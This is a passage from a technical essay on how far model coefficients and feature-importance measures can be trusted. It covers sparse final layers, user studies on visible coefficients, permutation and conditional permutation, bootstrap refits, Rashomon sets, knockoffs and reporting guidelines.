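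A single coefficient can also hide differences between people. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that a user with average tastes would choose a response with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time. Yet 42% of users prefer the response without the table. If tastes follow a normal distribution, a user one standard deviation above the average would choose the table about 72% of the time, and a user one standard deviation below would choose it about 35% of the time. Many users care about tables, but their opposite preferences largely cancel, so the average coefficient is close to zero.

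### Sparse final layers

Coefficients can also expose flaws in an existing network if its final layer is sparse enough to read. When Wong and colleagues refitted the last layers of image and text networks, they chose the sparsest version whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. The table gives the accuracy of the original and sparse layers, both in full and when limited to the features with the largest weights (ten for images, five for text).

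| Task | Original layer | Original, top features only | Sparse layer | Sparse, top features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (ImageNet) | 74.0% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| Scenes (ten classes) | 83.3% | 83.6% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Obscene comments | 80.4% | 50.0% | 77.3% | 72.4% |
| Insults | 72.7% | 50.0% | 77.1% | 75.8% |

Sparsity usually lowered accuracy by a few points, though it improved the detection of insults. As with the sentiment classifier described earlier, the top features alone preserved most of the accuracy of the sparse layers but usually not of the original ones. The exception was scene classification, where the original layer's top ten features preserved most of its accuracy. But the remaining features alone also reached 81.2% on scenes, so someone who read only the top ten would have missed other features that together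 classified scenes almost as well.

Earlier research had found that one network for detecting toxic comments treated mentions of religions, nationalities and other identities as signs of toxicity, and developers had trained a second network to avoid this bias. Wong and colleagues read the second network's sparse layer and found that it instead treated identity words as strong evidence against toxicity. These words made up 43% of the terms in the word clouds for its non-toxic features.

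They tested this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the network had classified correctly. The sparse version then classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic, and the network with its original final layer classified 62.2% as non-toxic. The second test was necessary because a sparse layer is a new classifier and may have flaws that the original lacks.

Sparse layers also helped explain individual mistakes. For over 30% of the sparse ImageNet classifier's errors, setting one feature to zero corrected the answer. Wong and colleagues showed annotators the misclassified photos with a picture representing the strongest feature for the wrong class. The annotators said the feature was present in the photo 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. The network had often responded to something people could also see, such as the red tips of a pair of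 maracas.

In the user study described at the start, each annotator saw five features, about a quarter of those the sparse layer uses for a class but a tiny fraction of the dense layer's 2,048. The annotators' better guesses about the sparse layer therefore show that a small sample of features is more informative about a sparse layer, but they don't show that its individual features are easier to understand.

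### What people do with visible coefficients

Even small models can be hard to follow. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which 1,000 participants tried to work out the predictions of supposedly interpretable models and how those predictions would change with the input. Their accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic and other operations rose.

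Being able to predict a model's output does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, through four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. All four groups saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed. In the first experiment, a fifth group had no model.

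Participants who saw the coefficients of a two-feature model were clearly better at guessing the model's predictions. They only had to remember that it added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Participants who saw the coefficients of an eight-feature model were worse at this than any other group, including those who saw no coefficients. One possible reason is that the eight-feature model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, which corrected for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms but may have looked like a mistake.

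Seeing the coefficients did not help people use the model better. On ordinary apartments, participants with the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than those with the hidden eight-feature model, although they said they were slightly more confident in it. They would have done better, on average, to accept the model's predictions unchanged.

More surprisingly, when the model greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, participants who could see the coefficients corrected the price less than those who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 people, using typical US prices, gave the same result.

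Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimates before seeing the model, and showing the coefficients made no detectable difference. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, visible coefficients again led to worse corrections for both unusual apartments. With it, the difference was not significant for either apartment (p = 0.996 and p = 0.10), though the second result leaves room for some remaining effect.

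These experiments involved laypeople and a single pricing task, so they don't show how a doctor or an engineer would use coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the three-bathroom apartment for that reason. The participants could see the same coefficient, but they were pricing one apartment after another and had no particular reason to look for a flaw.

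## Tests that show reliance better than coefficients do

One way to check a coefficient is to remove the feature and see how much worse the predictions get. Setting the feature to its average in every example, without retraining, measures how much the fixed classifier relies on it. Deleting the feature and retraining tests whether the other features can replace it.

Suppose a feature x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and raises the company's risk score by 1 per unit. Random noise with a variance of 0.25 also affects the score. The data mistakenly contain x twice, under two names, and a linear model gives each copy a coefficient of 0.5.

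| Change | Prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | x | 0.25 |
| Set one copy to its average | 0.5x | 0.50 |
| Remove one copy and retrain | x | 0.25 |
| Set both copies to their average | 0 | 1.25 |
| Remove both copies and retrain | 0 | 1.25 |

Setting one copy to its average doubles the error, so the model relies on that copy. Removing it and retraining doesn't increase the error, because the other copy's coefficient rises to 1. Only removing both raises the error by the full 1.00. Setting one copy at a time to its average and adding up the increases gives just 0.50, and with ten copies it would give 0.10.

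In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) call the result of removing a feature and retraining the model "algorithm reliance". This result compares two models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the feature.

### Shuffling a feature

An average can be an unrealistic value to insert, such as 0.1 of a pathogen mention. Permutation importance uses real values instead. An analyst measures the model's error, shuffles one feature's values among the examples, measures the error again, and averages the result over many shuffles. Shuffling one of the two copies above raises the error from 0.25 to 0.75.

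For a linear model fitted by least squares, shuffling a feature's values reveals nothing beyond its standardised coefficient. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves that shuffling raises the average squared error on the training data by twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. Setting the feature to its average raises the error by half as much. The formula no longer holds when the model is fitted with a penalty. If a strong penalty has shrunk a standardised feature's coefficient from 1 to 0.1, shuffling raises the error by 0.20, ten times what the formula gives.

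Shuffling can also create impossible examples. Hooker and Mentch note that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy values produces pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) also gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

A linear model applies the same formula to such cases, but a flexible model's predictions there can be little more than guesses. Hooker and Mentch simulated ten features with known effects, two of which had a correlation of about 0.9. With random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked these two above three others with the same effect, and often above one with a larger effect. With linear models, it ranked them correctly. Permutation importance is therefore riskier for a neural head than for a linear one.

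Even for a linear model, unrealistic examples can exaggerate a feature's importance. The two near-duplicate features described earlier had a correlation of 0.98 and coefficients of about 0.75 and −0.25. Together they explained 25% of the score's variance, which left an error of 0.75.

| Test | Extra error, first feature | Extra error, second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Set to its average | 0.56 | 0.06 |
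| Shuffle | 1.12 | 0.13 |
| Shuffle among similar examples | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Remove and retrain | 0.02 | 0.003 |

Removing both features adds only 0.25 to the error. Shuffling the first feature adds more than four times as much, because it creates many examples where the two features disagree, which they almost never do in real data. The model then does much worse than if it always predicted the average score.

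### Shuffling among similar examples

Conditional permutation, in the third row, shuffles a feature only among examples with similar values for the other features. Fisher and colleagues recommend matching examples directly when the other features take few values. Otherwise, they suggest predicting the feature from the others and shuffling only the residuals, which works if the residuals don't depend on the other features. With many features, exact matches are rare. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that the groups of similar examples may then have to be so broad that shuffling still creates unrealistic examples.

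Conditional permutation also gives highly correlated features very low scores, much as retraining does. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove that, for the best possible predictor and squared error, a feature's conditional permutation score is exactly twice the increase in error from removing the feature and retraining. They conclude that the usual division between methods that retrain and methods that don't is misleading, because both can estimate the same property of the data.

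That is reasonable for someone studying the data, but an auditor of a particular classifier still needs Fisher and colleagues' distinction. A scorecard does not rely on a feature its author left out, even if that feature would have improved its predictions.

An auditor may also need to measure outputs instead of accuracy. If a classifier gives weight to a feature that is pure noise, shuffling that feature changes the predictions but, on average, makes them no less accurate on new data. To find out whether race affects a score, it is therefore better to record how much the score changes after shuffling race.

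### Removing groups

Testing one feature at a time can rank features in the wrong order. *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share a signal and each has a coefficient of 5, while an independent third has a coefficient of 2.5. Removing one feature at a time and retraining makes the third look the most important.

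Suppose the shared signal and the third feature both have a variance of 1, and the first two features each add noise with a variance of 0.01. Removing one of the first two features then raises the error by 0.5, removing both raises it by about 100, and removing only the third raises it by 6.25. In the misalignment forecaster, too, the value of reading the dataset appeared only when coherence and spillover were removed together.

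Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features and then retrain the model. In their data on hourly bike rentals, for example, temperature looked important under a random forest's standard permutation measure but unimportant when they shuffled it alone and retrained. The data probably also contained the "feels-like" temperature, which could take its place. Removing both would show whether temperature matters.

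An analyst can group features that are strongly correlated or whose definitions overlap. It is best to choose the groups before seeing the results, since some of the many possible groups will look important by chance.

### Refitting on resampled data

A bootstrap shows whether a coefficient's sign and rank would stay the same with a different sample. The analyst draws as many examples as the original dataset has, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They repeat the whole training procedure, including the choice of penalty, and record each coefficient's sign and rank. After several hundred rounds, they can report how often each sign stayed the same.

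With 100 examples, the second near-duplicate's coefficient of −0.25 has a standard error of about 0.43. It would be positive in roughly 28% of refits and would outrank the first feature's coefficient in about 12%. The sum of the two coefficients would be positive in practically all of them.

Keeping the same sign in 90% of refits is weaker evidence than it sounds. It corresponds to an estimate only about 1.3 standard errors from zero, or a p-value of about 0.2. A coefficient that just reaches significance at the 5% level would keep its sign in about 97.5% of refits. If examples come in groups, as the forecaster's did, the analyst should resample whole groups, or the signs will look more stable than they are.

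A coefficient can keep the same sign across refits and still mislead, as a suppressor's would. Each refit also yields only one model, although other models may predict the same sample equally well.

### Importance across all good models

Fisher and colleagues address this problem by keeping the data fixed and varying the model. They choose a type of model and a reference model, and consider every model of that type whose error is at most slightly higher than the reference model's. They call these models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses describe the same event differently, and report the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among them.

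An analyst can drop a feature with little loss in performance if even the highest reliance on it among good models is small. If the lowest is large, every good model of that type relies heavily on the feature. When two features are identical, a good model can use either one without the other, so the range of reliance for each includes zero.

For least squares with standardised features, the range of a coefficient has a simple formula. If the error may rise by δ and the other coefficients can adjust, the coefficient can move in either direction by up to

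√(δ × VIF)

where VIF is the feature's variance inflation factor. For the near-duplicates, the VIF is about 25. Allowing the error to rise by 1% lets the first coefficient lie anywhere from 0.31 to 1.18 and the second from −0.69 to 0.18, so the second could have either sign. Message length, the suppressor in the earlier example, has a VIF of 1.6, and the same allowance gives a range of only −0.57 to −0.37. Its sign is well determined, even though length is unrelated to risk.

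Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, the proprietary score that ProPublica had imitated with a linear model. They fitted flexible models to the scores of 3,373 defendants in Florida and allowed errors up to about 10% above the reference model's.

| Features shuffled together | Increase in error across good models | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 0–56% | 0–73% |
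| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 77–261% | 62–296% |

They conclude that race and sex, or proxies for them, play at most a modest role in COMPAS, and possibly none. This conclusion is more cautious than one drawn from a single coefficient on race, but it assumes that at least one of the good models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. It also doesn't establish whether COMPAS uses race at all.

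The feature ranking from the single best model can differ from the ranking that other good models give. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) took 20 bootstrap samples of each dataset and compared the feature ranking from the best tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 good trees. On one dataset the rank correlation was 0.02, so the two rankings were practically unrelated. Only five datasets reached 0.7. The lists of the top five features agreed much better than the full rankings.

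Finding every good model is hard. In *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, Liu and Lodi (2026) extend exact methods for doing this from decision trees to sparse linear and logistic models. The user sets a maximum number of features, and the software finds every feature set within that limit that predicts nearly as well as the best one.

The range also covers only recorded features. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) gives a credit example in which the share of a borrower's accounts with a balance seemed to predict default when it was the only feature, but its importance interval included zero once the analysis included others. The paper's method widens the intervals to allow for missing features, but the analyst has to supply a limit on how much those features could matter.

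### Knockoffs

With hundreds of features, some will pass any of these tests by chance. Knockoffs limit the share of such false discoveries. For each real feature, the analyst generates a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no information about the label beyond what the real features contain. Swapping any real feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged.

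The analyst then trains one model on the real and fake features together and calculates, for each pair,

W = |real coefficient| − |fake coefficient|

If a feature adds nothing to the others, its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t therefore indicates how many useless ones have W above t. The method selects features above the lowest cutoff t at which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t)

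is no more than the chosen limit. If 40 features lie above the cutoff and 3 lie below its negative, the ratio is 4/40, which just meets a limit of 10%.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to an autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Enkhbayar kept the 512 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features with the highest average activation and tested which ones predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive. With 4,096 sentences and a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 features.

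The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of this particular list could be false. The limit also holds only if the copies match the real features' distribution. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, which almost never produces an exact zero, while autoencoder features are often exactly zero. The limit is therefore only approximate here. The result also comes from a single random seed.

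Knockoffs limit false discoveries but not missed ones, so Enkhbayar's results don't show that about 75% of the tested features are noise or spurious correlations, as he concludes. Of the 512 features, 332 had a positive W. If useless features are equally likely to have a positive or negative W, at least about 150 features carried some signal, more than the 129 selected. Enkhbayar also reports that selected features had 5.4 times the average absolute W of the others, but much of that gap arises because W was used to select them.

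The selected features help predict sentiment given the other features in the test, but the result doesn't show that Pythia uses them.

### Which measures give an irrelevant feature zero

Reyero Lobo and colleagues compared importance measures by a minimal requirement, that a feature should get zero importance if and only if it adds no information about the label once the other features are known. They simulated 5,000 examples with ten correlated features, some of them irrelevant in this sense, and trained gradient-boosted trees on them.

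Permutation, conditional permutation, and removing and retraining all gave the irrelevant feature an importance of about zero. Training a model on the feature alone did not, and neither did conditional SAGE, which divides a model's accuracy among the features much as SHAP divides one output. In theory, an irrelevant feature's coefficient is also zero, provided the linear or logistic model has the right form.

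The earlier least-squares examples show the difference. Disease mentions had a coefficient of 0 alongside pathogen mentions, while message length was a suppressor. These are the importances that each measure would give them, as shares of the risk score's variance:

| Measure | Disease mentions | Message length |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0 | 0.44 |
| Conditional permutation | 0 | 0.28 |
| Remove and retrain | 0 | 0.14 |
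| Conditional SAGE | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Feature alone | 0.16 | 0 |

By this definition, message length is relevant but disease mentions are not. Haufe and colleagues would prefer the last row, because they want suppressors to get zero. Someone deciding which features to collect would prefer the third row, because dropping message length makes predictions worse and dropping disease mentions doesn't.

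The requirement also fails for exact duplicates. Neither copy adds anything to the other, so both would count as irrelevant. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption.

Permutation importance can mislead in practice despite good theoretical results. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 examples with two features correlated at about 0.9, only one of which affected the outcome. Permutation importance overstated the importance of the other feature. Reyero Lobo and colleagues used far more data and weaker correlations, and they acknowledge that they know of no fully valid significance test for permutation importance.

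### What to report with coefficients

Anyone who publishes coefficients should include the following, so that readers can check an interpretation:

- The units of each feature and of the output.
- The spread of each feature: its mean and standard deviation, or, for a yes/no feature, the share of examples that have it.
- The correlations among the features, each feature's variance inflation factor, and any groups of near-duplicates.
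- The type and strength of the penalty, how the developer chose it, and whether training used standardised features.
- An interval for each coefficient and the share of bootstrap refits in which its sign stayed the same. For penalised coefficients, the report should add that the interval does not account for shrinkage.
- A removal test for each feature and each correlated group, with a clear statement of whether the developer retrained the model.
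- A check of each feature's name against human labels, with separate error rates for examples that have the feature and examples that lack it.
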